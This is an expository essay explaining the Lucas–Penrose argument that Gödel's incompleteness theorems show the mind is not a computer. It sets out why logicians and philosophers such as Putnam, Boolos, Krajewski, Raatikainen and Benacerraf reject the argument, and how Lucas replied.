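# Why most philosophers and logicians reject the Lucas–Penrose argument, and what their rejection shows

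## What did Lucas and Penrose argue?

The Lucas–Penrose argument is an attempt to show, from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, that the human mind is not a computer. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, published the argument in 1961. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician and physicist, took it up in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). They argue that any computer that does arithmetic without producing contradictions cannot prove some arithmetical truth that a human being can see is true. They conclude that the human being is not that computer and, since the same reasoning applies to every computer, that the mind is not a computer at all. Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument think it fails, though they do not all identify the same error.

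The argument is directed against mechanism, also called computationalism, which is the view that a Turing machine could do everything the mind does. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. The dispute about Gödel concerns only what the mind does in mathematics. Koellner states the thesis narrowly, as the claim that an idealised human mind and an idealised finite machine can have the same mathematical outputs. The idealised mind makes no mistakes and has unlimited time and paper. The thesis does not concern feeling or consciousness, or how the mind or the machine arrives at its results.

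### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference stated precisely enough that a mechanical procedure can check whether a string of symbols is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms state the basic facts about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction (if something holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every whole number). A machine can therefore list the system's theorems by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, testing whether each one is a proof, and printing the last line of those that are.

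Penrose (1990) describes a Turing machine as a device with a finite number of internal states and a fixed, finite list of instructions. It reads marks on an endless tape one at a time. At each step it keeps or changes the mark, moves one place, and passes into another state or halts. Mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several quite different definitions of "algorithm", and all of them turned out to be equivalent to the one based on Turing machines.

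As noted above, a Turing machine can list the theorems of any formal system. Conversely, Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that for any arithmetical sentences a Turing machine prints, some formal system has exactly those sentences and their logical consequences as its theorems. Theorems about formal systems therefore also apply to computers, and few critics have disputed this part of the argument.

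A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property because a consistent system can still prove something false.

The difference between consistency and soundness disappears for P-sentences, Penrose's name for claims that a particular computation never halts (logicians call them Π1 sentences). Goldbach's conjecture is one. A program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and halt if it finds one, and the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that this program runs forever. If a P-sentence is false, its computation halts after finitely many steps, and even a weak system of arithmetic can prove this by writing out the steps. If such a system also proved the false P-sentence, it would contradict itself. So a consistent system with that much arithmetic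 proves no false P-sentences.

### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem is a conditional statement about any formal system F that contains elementary arithmetic. If F is consistent, then F does not prove a certain sentence G(F), called the Gödel sentence of F, and G(F) is true.

The usual statement of the first incompleteness theorem, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that there are sentences F can neither prove nor disprove. Lucas and Penrose need only the part about proof, that F cannot prove its Gödel sentence if F is consistent. Proving the full statement from consistency alone requires a slightly different sentence, an improvement that Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, credits to Barkley Rosser (1936).

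Gödel built the sentence by giving every formula, and every string of formulas, a number of its own. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check, so some arithmetical formula is true of two numbers x and y exactly when x is the number of a proof in F of the formula numbered y. Next, consider formulas with a blank in them, such as "n is even", where n marks the blank. One such formula is this:

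*No number is the number of a proof in F of the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula n with the number n.*

This formula also has a number, k. Filling its blank with k gives G(F), so G(F) is the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula k with k. G(F) is therefore true exactly when F has no proof of G(F). It is also a P-sentence, since it amounts to the claim that a search through all the proofs in F for a proof of G(F) never halts.

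Suppose F proves G(F). That proof has a number, and F can verify by calculation that the number belongs to a proof of G(F). So F proves that G(F) has a proof in F, which is the negation of G(F), and F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looks back on his paper and calls Gödel's theorem a sophisticated form of the Cretan's paradox, "This statement is untrue". Unlike the paradox, Gödel's sentence produces no contradiction, because it concerns provability in one system, which arithmetic can express, and not truth, which arithmetic cannot express.

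The second incompleteness theorem follows from formalizing that short proof in F. The proof established "if F is consistent, then G(F)", and it used only reasoning that F can formalize. F therefore proves this conditional, which Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, gives as the essential step. If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

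### One machine and its successors

A machine M can list the theorems of PA. It eventually prints 2 + 2 = 4, the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and everything else that PA proves, including "if PA is consistent, then G(PA)". If PA is consistent, M never prints G(PA) itself.

People seem able to show that G(PA) is true, although PA cannot prove it. The axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, and its rules of inference lead from truths only to truths, so PA proves nothing false. PA is therefore consistent, and G(PA) is true. George Boolos, a logician at MIT who rejected Penrose's argument, granted this much for the sake of argument in a comment published alongside Penrose's summary, but he was not willing to grant it for systems strong enough to formalize most of mathematics.

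Adding the missing sentence as an axiom produces a system with a new Gödel sentence. Let PA₁ be PA with G(PA) added as an axiom, and let M₁ list the theorems of PA₁. M₁ prints G(PA). But a proof in PA₁ may use the new axiom, so "x is the number of a proof in PA₁" is a different arithmetical relation from the one for PA. Applying Gödel's construction to this relation gives a new sentence, G(PA₁). Every axiom of PA₁ is true, so PA₁ is consistent, G(PA₁) is true, and M₁ never prints it. Adding G(PA₁) as an axiom gives PA₂, which has its own Gödel sentence, and so on.

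Adding the whole series at once does not help either. A finite rule generates all these extra axioms, so a machine can follow it, and the resulting system, PA with G(PA), G(PA₁), G(PA₂) and the rest, is another formal system with a Gödel sentence that it does not prove. Lucas (1961) foresaw this reply in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. He described a machine with such a rule as having a "Goedelizing operator", and answered that it is simply a different machine, to which the same argument applies.

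Adding the negation of G(PA) to PA gives a system that is consistent, since PA does not prove G(PA), but not sound, since one of its axioms is false. Lucas mistakenly wrote near the start of his paper that a consistent system proves only truths, though some pages later he described this very system as consistent and "unsound". The mistake does not affect his use of the theorem, because Gödel sentences are P-sentences, and any P-sentence that a consistent system proves is true.

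### Lucas's argument of 1961

A version of the argument predates Lucas. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machine thought, listed a "Mathematical Objection" among the views he opposed. He preferred to state it using his own theorem about machines. A machine can be asked a question of the form "Consider the machine specified as follows. Will it ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" If the machine described stands in a certain simple relation to the one being questioned, the answer will be wrong or will never come. The objector infers that machines have a disability that the human intellect lacks.

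Turing replied that nobody had offered any sort of proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that any superiority we feel is over one machine at a time, the one "over which we have scored our petty triumph", and that we cannot beat all machines at once.

Eight years later Ernest Nagel and James Newman ended their popular book *Gödel's Proof* on a similar thought, that the human mind is more powerful than any machine "yet envisaged". Krajewski notes that this wording was careful, since it leaves room for kinds of machines nobody had thought of. He also finds the idea in Emil Post, a pioneer of the theory of computation, who wrote it down in 1941 but rejected the inference that man is not a machine.

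Lucas was less guarded. His argument, put into steps, is this:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and a finite number of initial assumptions. Write the operations as rules of inference and the assumptions as axioms, and everything the machine can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system F. A randomising device makes no difference, provided it chooses only among permitted operations, because F covers every choice open to it.
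2. Minds can state truths of arithmetic. A machine that models the mind must do so too, and F must therefore contain arithmetic.
3. F is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence whatever, and people are not prepared to assert just anything.
4. By the first incompleteness theorem, F does not prove G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
5. A human being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
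6. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot, and this machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
7. The reasoning used nothing special about the machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas's central claim is that for any consistent machine F that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula G(F) that F cannot produce as being true, but "which we can see to be true". Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, which F can prove as well. To see that G(F) is true, we also have to know that F is consistent. Critics have attacked this premise most, though Lucas recognised it and defended it at length.

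Lucas replied to Turing that he was claiming only that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better. Machines already did sums better than people in 1961, and he expected them to surpass people at much else. A single difference is enough for his claim, even if it concerns a trivial formula. A second machine can produce the formula that the first could not, but this doesn't answer Lucas. A mechanist holds that some one machine can do everything the mind can do, and so must choose a machine and keep to it. Lucas describes a game in which the mechanist first names a machine and Lucas then looks for its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist changes the machine, Lucas gets another turn.

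The game explains why Lucas later called his argument a schema for disproving each mechanist proposal as it comes, and denied that it was a single knock-down proof. He wrote that it had a "hard negative" part, addressed to the mechanist who has named a machine, and a "hand-waving positive" part, addressed to intelligent bystanders, claiming that some reply of this sort will always be available. This description is fair, but it also shows a weak point in the argument. Step 7 is a claim about every machine, including machines that nobody will ever write down, so winning each round actually played does not establish it.

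Lucas also explained why he used Gödel's theorem instead of Turing's, which is easier to prove and is directly about machines. Turing's theorem sets a limit on what computers can do. Lucas thought Gödel's theorem also identifies a truth beyond that limit that a rational being can recognize, and an argument that minds differ from machines needs both the limit and the truth.

### Penrose's version of 1989

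Penrose (1996), replying to critics of his second book, recalls that he held something close to the computational view of mind until he attended a course of lectures on logic at Cambridge in 1952–53. He concluded from the lectures that no fixed set of rules that people trust can capture all of human reasoning, because anyone who trusts the rules must also accept a truth that cannot be derived from them.

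*The Emperor's New Mind* contains a version of this for Turing machines that is shorter than Gödel's and works the same way. Number all the computations that act on a single number, and write C_q(n) for computation q acting on n. Let A be any procedure for detecting computations that never halt: it takes q and n, and it halts to signal that C_q(n) never halts. Assume that A is sound, meaning that C_q(n) never halts whenever A(q, n) does, though A may fail to detect some computations that never halt. Since A(n, n) depends only on n, it is one of the numbered computations, say computation k, so A(n, n) is the same computation as C_k(n) for every n. When n is k, A(k, k) is the same computation as C_k(k). If this computation halted, the soundness of A would imply that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So C_k(k) never halts, and we have shown this even though A cannot detect it.

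The argument depends on A being sound. Anyone who knows that A is sound knows something that A cannot establish, and so is not using A alone to find out which computations run for ever.

Penrose saw that this does not yet refute mechanism. If a mathematician's judgements of truth come from some algorithm F, then G(F) is true but the mathematician cannot judge it to be true. This is not a contradiction, because the mathematician may have no way to know what F is, let alone to be convinced that F is valid. Penrose thought Lucas's argument went no further than this, and he set out to broaden it.

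Penrose first argues that different mathematicians do not use fundamentally different algorithms, because mathematical arguments are communicable. A correct proof that convinces one mathematician will convince another who has fully grasped it, and he holds that the same is true of the reasoning that leads to Gödel sentences. He concludes that if mathematicians use algorithms at all, these are equivalent, and there is in effect one system F common to the whole profession.

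Penrose then asks whether mathematicians could know F to be the system they use. They could not, because they could then construct G(F) and know that it was true, although it is not provable in F. The mechanist must therefore claim that mathematicians use an algorithm so complicated or obscure that its validity can never be known. Penrose objects that mathematics is not a "horrendously complicated dogma" handed down by rules that nobody can understand. Mathematicians accept a proof because they can break it down into simple and obvious steps. He calls this argument as blatant a reduction to absurdity as one can hope for, "short of an actual mathematical proof".

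The qualification matters because the two parts of the reasoning, which *Shadows of the Mind* separates, differ greatly in strength. Penrose there gives the label G to a conclusion he had already drawn in the earlier book, that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true in mathematics. He noted with some satisfaction that none of the nine commentators he was replying to had disputed it. One of them, the philosopher David Chalmers, wrote in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that it seems to be correct.

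It can be correct, however, without mechanism being false. "Mathematicians use no knowably sound algorithm" is true if they use no algorithm. It is also true if they use a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound, or an unsound one. To get from there to the denial of mechanism Penrose has to exclude the other cases, and in 1989 he did this by an appeal to what mathematics is like, which is evidence of a kind but not a theorem. (His second argument, in section 3.16 of *Shadows*, starts from the supposition "I am F" and is meant to do without the appeal.)

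### The argument and its conclusion

The Lucas–Penrose argument is one case for anti-mechanism, the view that the mind is not a machine, and someone can reject the argument and keep the view. According to Lucas, Gödel rejected mechanism because he thought that people can go on finding new definitions and stronger axioms beyond any fixed rule. Yet Krajewski, who sets out to refute Lucas and Penrose, cites Gödel as his chief authority for the claim that the incompleteness theorems alone do not imply that the mind is not a machine. Penrose describes another of his critics, the logician Solomon Feferman, as himself writing from a "non-computational standpoint". Lucas also remarks that many philosophers have thought mechanism absurd for reasons unrelated to logic: people joke, mumble, contradict themselves and nod, and do not sit around printing theorems.

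Refuting the argument removes one objection to mechanism but gives it no other support. A critic can find the error in step 5 of Lucas's reasoning without having an opinion on whether the mind is a machine.

Penrose's best-known idea is that consciousness depends on undiscovered, non-computable physics at the border between the quantum and the classical world. He offers it to explain how a brain could do what no computer can. Whether the Gödelian argument is sound does not depend on it.

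## Why do critics say the argument assumes what it cannot show?

In the fifth step of Lucas's argument, a person sees that G(F) is true. This step depends on knowing that F is consistent, and critics say that nothing in the argument provides this knowledge. Without it, the person knows only that if F is consistent, G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too, so the person has not yet done anything the machine cannot do.

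The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared, in reply to Nagel and Newman's book. Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, calls it the standard objection. Lucas himself states it clearly, as a question about where the words "I can see that" belong. Putnam allows him this much:

*I can see that, if F is consistent, G(F) is true.*

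To differ from the machine, Lucas needs this:

*If F is consistent, I can see that G(F) is true.*

The second sentence does not follow from the first. Someone holding a sealed lottery ticket can see that the ticket wins if the number inside is the one drawn. But the number being the one drawn doesn't mean the holder can see that the ticket wins.

Long experience with a machine does not show that it is consistent either. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, compares the machine to a person who shares your office and talks sensibly for fifteen years, then one day starts saying things that are completely insane. Only a proof would establish consistency, and Rucker expects that a machine equal to a human mind would be far too complex for anyone to prove it consistent. Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thinks Lucas's argument fails at the same point.

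### Two systems that looked alike in 1961

PA is a misleading example because people already have good grounds for thinking it consistent. The difficulty is easier to see in systems made by adding a conjecture to PA. Let X be any P-sentence, and let PA + X be PA with X added as an axiom. Then PA + X is consistent exactly when X is true. If X is true, all the axioms of PA + X are true, so PA + X never proves a contradiction. If X is false, PA proves its negation, as it does for every false P-sentence, so PA + X proves both X and its negation.

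When Lucas published his paper in 1961, nobody knew whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Euler's eighteenth-century conjecture that a fifth power cannot be the sum of four positive fifth powers was also unsettled. Both conjectures are P-sentences. A mechanist could have proposed one machine for PA + Fermat and another for PA + Euler, and Lucas could have written down a Gödel sentence for each by the same routine.

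In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found by computer that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. PA + Euler had therefore always been inconsistent. It proved every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so that sentence was false. PA + Fermat is consistent, because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, as Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Anyone who had claimed in 1961 to see that both Gödel sentences were true would have been wrong about one of them. Gödel's construction doesn't show which one. Finding out took a computer search for Euler's conjecture and decades of new number theory for Fermat's Last Theorem.

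Lucas's claim covers every consistent machine that does arithmetic, and so every consistent system of the form PA + X. Someone who could always see that a consistent system is consistent could settle any P-sentence X. If X is true, this person would see that PA + X is consistent. If X is false, running the computation would eventually show that it halts. Turing proved that no machine can settle all such questions, so a person with the power that Lucas's fifth step requires would already surpass every machine, and the argument would not need Gödel's theorem. Raatikainen compares this power to an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no program can decide, and finds no reason to think that humans have it.

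### How sure can anyone be?

People may still know that some systems are consistent, but Raatikainen holds that confidence comes in degrees and drops as systems grow stronger. Hardly anyone doubts the consistency of very weak systems of arithmetic, and PA is almost as secure. Some doubt may linger about second-order arithmetic, which adds axioms about sets of numbers, and about ZFC, the set theory on which most mathematicians rely. For the strongest extensions of ZFC, which assert that enormous infinite sets exist, the evidence may be little more than the fact that nobody has yet derived a contradiction. An argument that generalizes from PA to any machine does not account for these differences.

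Boolos granted the point about PA but not about stronger systems, and gave his reasons in his comment on Penrose. For ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, he argued that we can see only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. He told a story, which he said was true, in which one distinguished set theorist sent another a purported proof that a favourite extension of ZF was inconsistent. The recipient found the mistake on about page 39. He may well have been confident beforehand that there was a mistake, but he did not know it. Boolos asked how anyone could be certain that no million-page derivation of "0 = 1" from our present axioms will turn up two hundred years from now.

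Boolos also answered Penrose's point that mathematicians quickly convince one another of new proofs. Their agreement may show only that the new result follows from the rest of accepted mathematics, and it does not show that the rest is free of contradiction.

History supports this caution. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system meant to derive arithmetic. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it led to a contradiction. Frege's axioms allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and such a set would be a member of itself exactly if it were not. Martin Davis, another logician who commented on Penrose, lists four more who seriously proposed systems of logic that later proved inconsistent: Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Barkley Rosser. All four understood the subject well, and Rosser also strengthened Gödel's incompleteness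 theorem. Davis adds that mathematicians came to trust ZFC slowly, over almost a century, and not through a sudden insight.

Krajewski gives another example, New Foundations, a set theory that Quine proposed in 1937. Its consistency was still an open question when Krajewski wrote in 2020, and he remarked that no amount of "standing outside" the system would answer it. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked proof of its consistency in 2024. So people can sometimes establish consistency, but they do it by ordinary and sometimes very long mathematical work, which starts from its own assumptions.

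In 1961 Lucas allowed for informal consistency arguments that go outside the system and that nobody could formalize completely. Raatikainen replies that if such arguments fall short of mathematical certainty, a mechanist can accept them. If they are as certain as a proof, he argues, people must be using axioms that no formal system could contain, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to believe that. For any given system, the theorem shows only that there is some truth the system cannot prove, and a stronger system can always prove it.

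### A method for beating every consistent machine

Lucas might still hope for a method that defeats every consistent machine, whether or not anyone has checked the machine's consistency. Krajewski proves that if a computer could carry out such a method, the method's answers would contradict one another.

He asks very little of the method. It takes the number of a machine, in some fixed list of all Turing machines, and returns a sentence of arithmetic. If the machine is consistent, the method must return a sentence that the machine never prints. The sentence does not have to be a Gödel sentence or even true. If the machine is inconsistent, the method may return anything, or run forever without an answer. The proof is short:

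1. Build a machine K that applies the method to every machine on the list and prints each answer it gets. K works on many cases in turn, a few steps at a time, so a case that runs forever does not hold up the others.
2. Suppose that all the answers together are consistent. K prints these answers and nothing else, so K is a consistent machine.
3. The method must therefore return, for K, a sentence that K never prints.
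4. But K prints every answer that the method returns, including its answer for K.
5. This is a contradiction, so the answers taken together are inconsistent.

Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, points out that Gödel's construction is a method of this kind, so the theorem applies to what Lucas does. Cheng also shows that the same proof works with any property in place of consistency. With soundness, for example, a computable method for beating every sound machine must at some point return a false sentence. Krajewski had separately proved the soundness version to use against Penrose.

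The trouble arises because the method also produces Gödel sentences for inconsistent machines, and those sentences are false, as with PA + Euler. Ordinary arithmetic refutes each of them, so anyone who asserts even one along with ordinary arithmetic contradicts themselves.

No program can apply the obvious remedy of answering only when the machine is consistent, because a second result shows that no program can list exactly the consistent machines. If one could, another machine could print the theorems of PA together with the Gödel sentence of every machine on the list. All these sentences would be true, so this new machine would be consistent and would itself be on the list. It would then print its own Gödel sentence, which a consistent machine cannot do. It follows that no program can decide, for every machine, whether the machine is consistent. A search through the consequences of what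 a machine prints will eventually find a contradiction if the machine is inconsistent, but otherwise the search goes on forever without ever establishing that the machine is consistent.

Some readers have complained that Krajewski unfairly considers only methods that a computer could follow, since Lucas argues that minds are not limited to these. Krajewski replies that someone who picks out the consistent machines by a power no computer has is already assuming what the argument was supposed to prove. This is right as a criticism of a proof, but it leaves open whether people have such a power. The theorem shows only that nobody can get one from Gödel's construction, which is mechanical.

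### Lucas's reply: the mechanist must vouch for the machine

Lucas does not think he has to establish the machine's consistency. In his view, a mechanist who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be ready to say whether it is consistent. Lucas compares the procedure to a two-stage examination. If the mechanist will not vouch for the machine's consistency, it fails the preliminary examination. If he will, Lucas has the premise he needs, "on the word of the mechanist", and the machine fails the final because it cannot assert its Gödel sentence. Lucas is not worried by the lack of a general test for consistency, because we can still sometimes tell whether a system is consistent, and he cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof of the consistency of arithmetic.

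Lucas also asks a hesitant mechanist whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, he argues, it is inconsistent and cannot be a model of a mind. If it would not, there is a sentence it does not prove, so it is consistent, and the mind can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. He thinks a mechanist who doesn't know the answer should find out.

This has some force against a mechanist who presents a particular machine and guarantees that it is consistent. Raatikainen agrees that nobody can claim, without contradiction, that we know with mathematical certainty both that a specific system F matches the human mind and that F is consistent. He calls this "a rather minute victory", because mechanists need not claim so much. They might think F consistent because it avoids the known paradoxes and nobody has derived a contradiction from it, much as a physicist trusts a well-tested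 theory. If Lucas takes their word for it, his belief in G(F) is no better supported than theirs. His knowledge of G(F) would also rest on their testimony, although elsewhere in the same paper he insists that a mathematical truth does not rest on the testimony of whoever points it out.

The mechanist's assurance that F is consistent helps the machine as much as it helps Lucas. F can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) holds, so it can derive G(F) once it is given its own consistency as a premise. Lucas could object that F with an extra premise is a different machine, but he too would be relying on an extra premise rather than on his own insight, so the comparison would no longer be fair.

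Asking the mechanist about the Gödel sentence only moves the problem. "No, it would not affirm it" is true exactly when the machine is consistent, so a mechanist who can always answer correctly can always tell whether a machine is consistent. Krajewski objects that this credits the mechanist with a power that no machine has, which is again the point in dispute. Lucas half-jokingly suggests that the mechanist might be "the Prince of Darkness himself". A human mechanist who had proposed PA + Fermat in 1961 would have needed more than thirty years to find the answer. Lucas can fairly decline to consider a machine until somebody has certified it consistent, but then his argument covers only certified machines, and not all machines as he concluded.

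### Do human mistakes matter?

Lucas's third step was that a machine must be consistent to be a model of the mind. But people contradict themselves and make mistakes, including in mathematics. Turing had already argued, in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, that the theorems rule out intelligence in a machine that must never be wrong but do not limit the intelligence of a machine that can make mistakes.

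The computer scientist McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, thinks the third step rests on confusing computers with formal systems of logic. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, but a computer need not draw every conclusion that follows. McDermott imagines a program that gives sensible answers about whether the earth is flat and replies to any other statement P with "P and not-P". Its output is contradictory, but it still answers correctly about the earth. The program's instructions are definite, and they do not commit it to every sentence. So a machine could contradict itself now and then, as people do, and still be a plausible model of a person.

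Lucas answered in 1961 that our contradictions are like occasional malfunctions, since we correct them when we notice them. Penrose developed this idea in *Shadows of the Mind*, where he set aside "slips" that a mathematician might make within a consistent overall scheme. He allowed that a robot mathematician could make mistakes too, provided that it could correct them by its own standards. He held that the argument depends on what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true, and he imagined the robot attaching a special mark to such assertions.

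The appeal to correction is weaker than it looks, because a machine that corrects itself can do things that no formal system can. Take a program that prints, of every computation, that it never halts. It also runs all the computations, a few steps at a time, and withdraws the claim about any that halts. It eventually withdraws every false claim and never withdraws a true one, so the surviving claims are exactly the true P-sentences. No consistent formal system proves all of those, since it would have to prove its own Gödel sentence. The program is crude, and nobody can tell from its output at any moment which claims are final. But if the ideal that matters is what would survive all correction, Gödel's theorem does not rule out a machine with such an ideal. Putnam argued in 1995 that simulating mathematicians who change their minds requires a program that can revise its output, and that the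 theorem does not apply to such programs.

Penrose's unassailable assertions are meant to be firmer than this. The robot marks them at a definite moment, so a machine could list them, and the theorem does apply to that list if it is consistent. But Penrose then needs mathematicians to make no mistakes in what they regard as unassailable, and the evidence is against him. McDermott cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error nobody publicly exposed until 1890. The theorem turned out to be true, so mathematicians had accepted a faulty proof but not a false conclusion. Frege's system is a better example, because its axioms led to a contradiction. Penrose suggested that mathematicians may have become more careful since the excessive boldness of Frege's time. Church, Curry, Quine and Rosser, however, all worked decades after Russell's letter and knew about it.

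McDermott complains that Penrose wants unassailability "to be both informal and guaranteed accurate". If unassailability is a feeling of complete certainty, Frege presumably had it about axioms that turned out to be inconsistent. If it means being correct, people cannot tell by introspection which of their beliefs are unassailable, and the robot in Penrose's argument could not tell which statements to mark.

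Penrose also argued that mathematicians could not reasonably believe that F underlies their unassailable beliefs while doubting that F is sound, so anyone who accepts F as the basis of his own reasoning must also accept G(F). McDermott disagrees, because if somebody showed him a program listing and said that it embodied him, he would have every reason to expect some of its conclusions to be wrong. A person can believe each of his considered judgements without believing that the process that produces them never fails, just as an author can stand by every sentence of a long book and still expect it to contain errors.

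Lucas admits that his Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against a mechanist who says that we are machines with a contradiction buried so deep that it may not surface in a lifetime. He objects instead that a mechanist who thinks reason is inconsistent undermines his own use of rational argument. That does not seem to follow. Large computer programs contain bugs and still work well in ordinary use, as Krajewski remarks, and everyday mathematics carried on undisturbed when the paradoxes of set theory appeared around 1900. Like Lucas, Krajewski finds it very implausible that the human mind is hopelessly inconsistent, but he denies that anyone can prove that it is not.

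Raatikainen thinks that doubts about human consistency miss the main point. We can define what the human mind can prove, in the strict sense, to include only truths, so that whatever people can prove is consistent and their mistakes don't count. The standard objection still holds, because we would still have to find out whether a particular system F, with its axioms written out, is consistent. We cannot infer that from the consistency of our own proofs unless we already know that F proves nothing we could not prove ourselves.

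## Could the mind be a machine without our knowing which one?

Lucas's argument starts when somebody proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind. A mechanist can instead make the weaker claim that some machine or other matches the mind, without saying which. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf (2003) rebuilt Lucas's argument step by step to see whether it refutes this weaker claim. He concluded that it does not, and that at most it shows that if I am a machine, I cannot find out which one.

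### Benacerraf's three assumptions

Benacerraf uses "prove" in the strict sense that Lucas's argument needs, in which people can prove only truths. I will call everything I can prove, and everything that follows from it by logic, my output. Truths never lead to a contradiction, so my output is consistent. This reasoning is itself a proof, so I can prove that my output is consistent.

Now suppose that a machine W matches me. Benacerraf divides this supposition into three assumptions:

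1. I can prove that W does elementary arithmetic.
2. I can prove that everything W prints belongs to my output.
3. W prints everything in my output.

Together these assumptions lead to a contradiction. I can prove that my output is consistent and, by the second assumption, that W prints nothing outside it, so I can prove that W is consistent. The first assumption lets me express W's consistency as an arithmetical sentence, and by the third assumption, W prints that sentence. By the second incompleteness theorem, a machine that does arithmetic and prints the sentence expressing its own consistency is inconsistent. But W is consistent, because everything it prints belongs to my output, which is consistent.

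At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false. Lucas rejects the third and concludes that no machine can prove everything he can. Benacerraf replies that Gödel's theorems do not show that the third is the false one. We can reject the second instead, in which case W may match me exactly even though I cannot prove it. Benacerraf writes that if I am such a machine, my own nature prevents me from obeying the injunction "KNOW THYSELF".

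The contradiction arises even if I don't recognise W as myself. Suppose an engineer hands me the complete program of a robot that, unknown to both of us, can prove exactly what I can. By the same reasoning, I cannot prove both that the robot does arithmetic and that I can prove everything it prints. One person to whom Benacerraf explained this concluded that psychology as we know it must be impossible, but Benacerraf took no side.

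He also noticed that the argument depends heavily on how the machine is described to Lucas. Gödel's construction starts from a program. "The machine in that sealed box" picks out a machine, and so would "the machine that I am", but neither description gives the program, so nobody can build a Gödel sentence from it.

Benacerraf added an appendix that casts doubt on his own reconstruction. He considers a sentence K that amounts to "I cannot prove K". If I could prove K, it would be true, since I prove only truths, and then I could not prove it. So I cannot prove K. But that is what K states, so I have proved it. The contradiction comes from the principles about proof that Benacerraf had used on Lucas's behalf, and it involves no machine. He could only hope that some version of those principles would survive.

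### Lucas's rejoinder

In *Satan stultified*, first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) objects that Benacerraf has turned a dialogue into a monologue. Benacerraf had argued that Lucas could be a machine even if he could find a flaw in every machine a human opponent could design, since another machine might be able to do the same. Lucas agrees that another machine might. But he replies that the mechanist did not claim he was that other machine, and that if the mechanist now makes this claim, he can look for a flaw in that machine too.

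Lucas thinks mechanism is "too empty to be worth holding" if the mechanist never specifies which machine the mind is. If I ask what sort of machine I am, such a mechanist can only answer that I am the machine I am. Lucas holds that we need to worry about mechanism only if somebody could in principle know our program and predict what we do.

The claim that the mind is some unspecified machine can be supported by evidence and has consequences for mathematics. A physiologist might find good evidence that nerve cells obey computable laws, and conclude that some program reproduces what a brain does, long before anyone could write the program down. And if a consistent machine matches the idealised mathematician, its Gödel sentence is a truth of arithmetic that no human being could ever prove.

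Lucas also charges Benacerraf's mechanist with omega-inconsistency. A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it lacks the property. One example is PA with the negation of G(PA) added, which proves that some number codes a proof of G(PA) and also proves, for each particular number, that it does not. According to Lucas, the mechanist likewise says that some program matches Lucas while knowing that, for each particular program, there is an argument that it does not.

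This goes beyond what Benacerraf conceded. His result is that I cannot prove that I am machine number j. Lucas needs the stronger claim that I can prove that I am *not* machine number j, whatever j is. If some machine does match me, proving that it does not would mean proving a falsehood, so the stronger claim can be true only if mechanism is false. Lucas says he could check whether the machine's output falls within his own, and would know if it did. But the output is infinite, and the example of PA + Fermat shows how hard it can be to establish even that a machine is consistent.

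Lucas also tries to repair the step that Putnam had attacked. He supposes that he is a consistent machine T. While supposing this, he says, he cannot also claim to be unable to see that T's Gödel sentence is true, because Gödel's reasoning shows him that it is. He admits that somebody else could say, without contradiction, that T is consistent and that Lucas cannot see that its Gödel sentence is true. He concludes that nobody can accept mechanism about himself without absurdity.

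The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to say even though it may well be true. The mechanist's claim about Lucas may be of this kind. Lucas's inability to assert it sensibly is no evidence that it is false. Supposing that T is consistent gets Lucas only as far as Putnam's conditional, which T can also prove.

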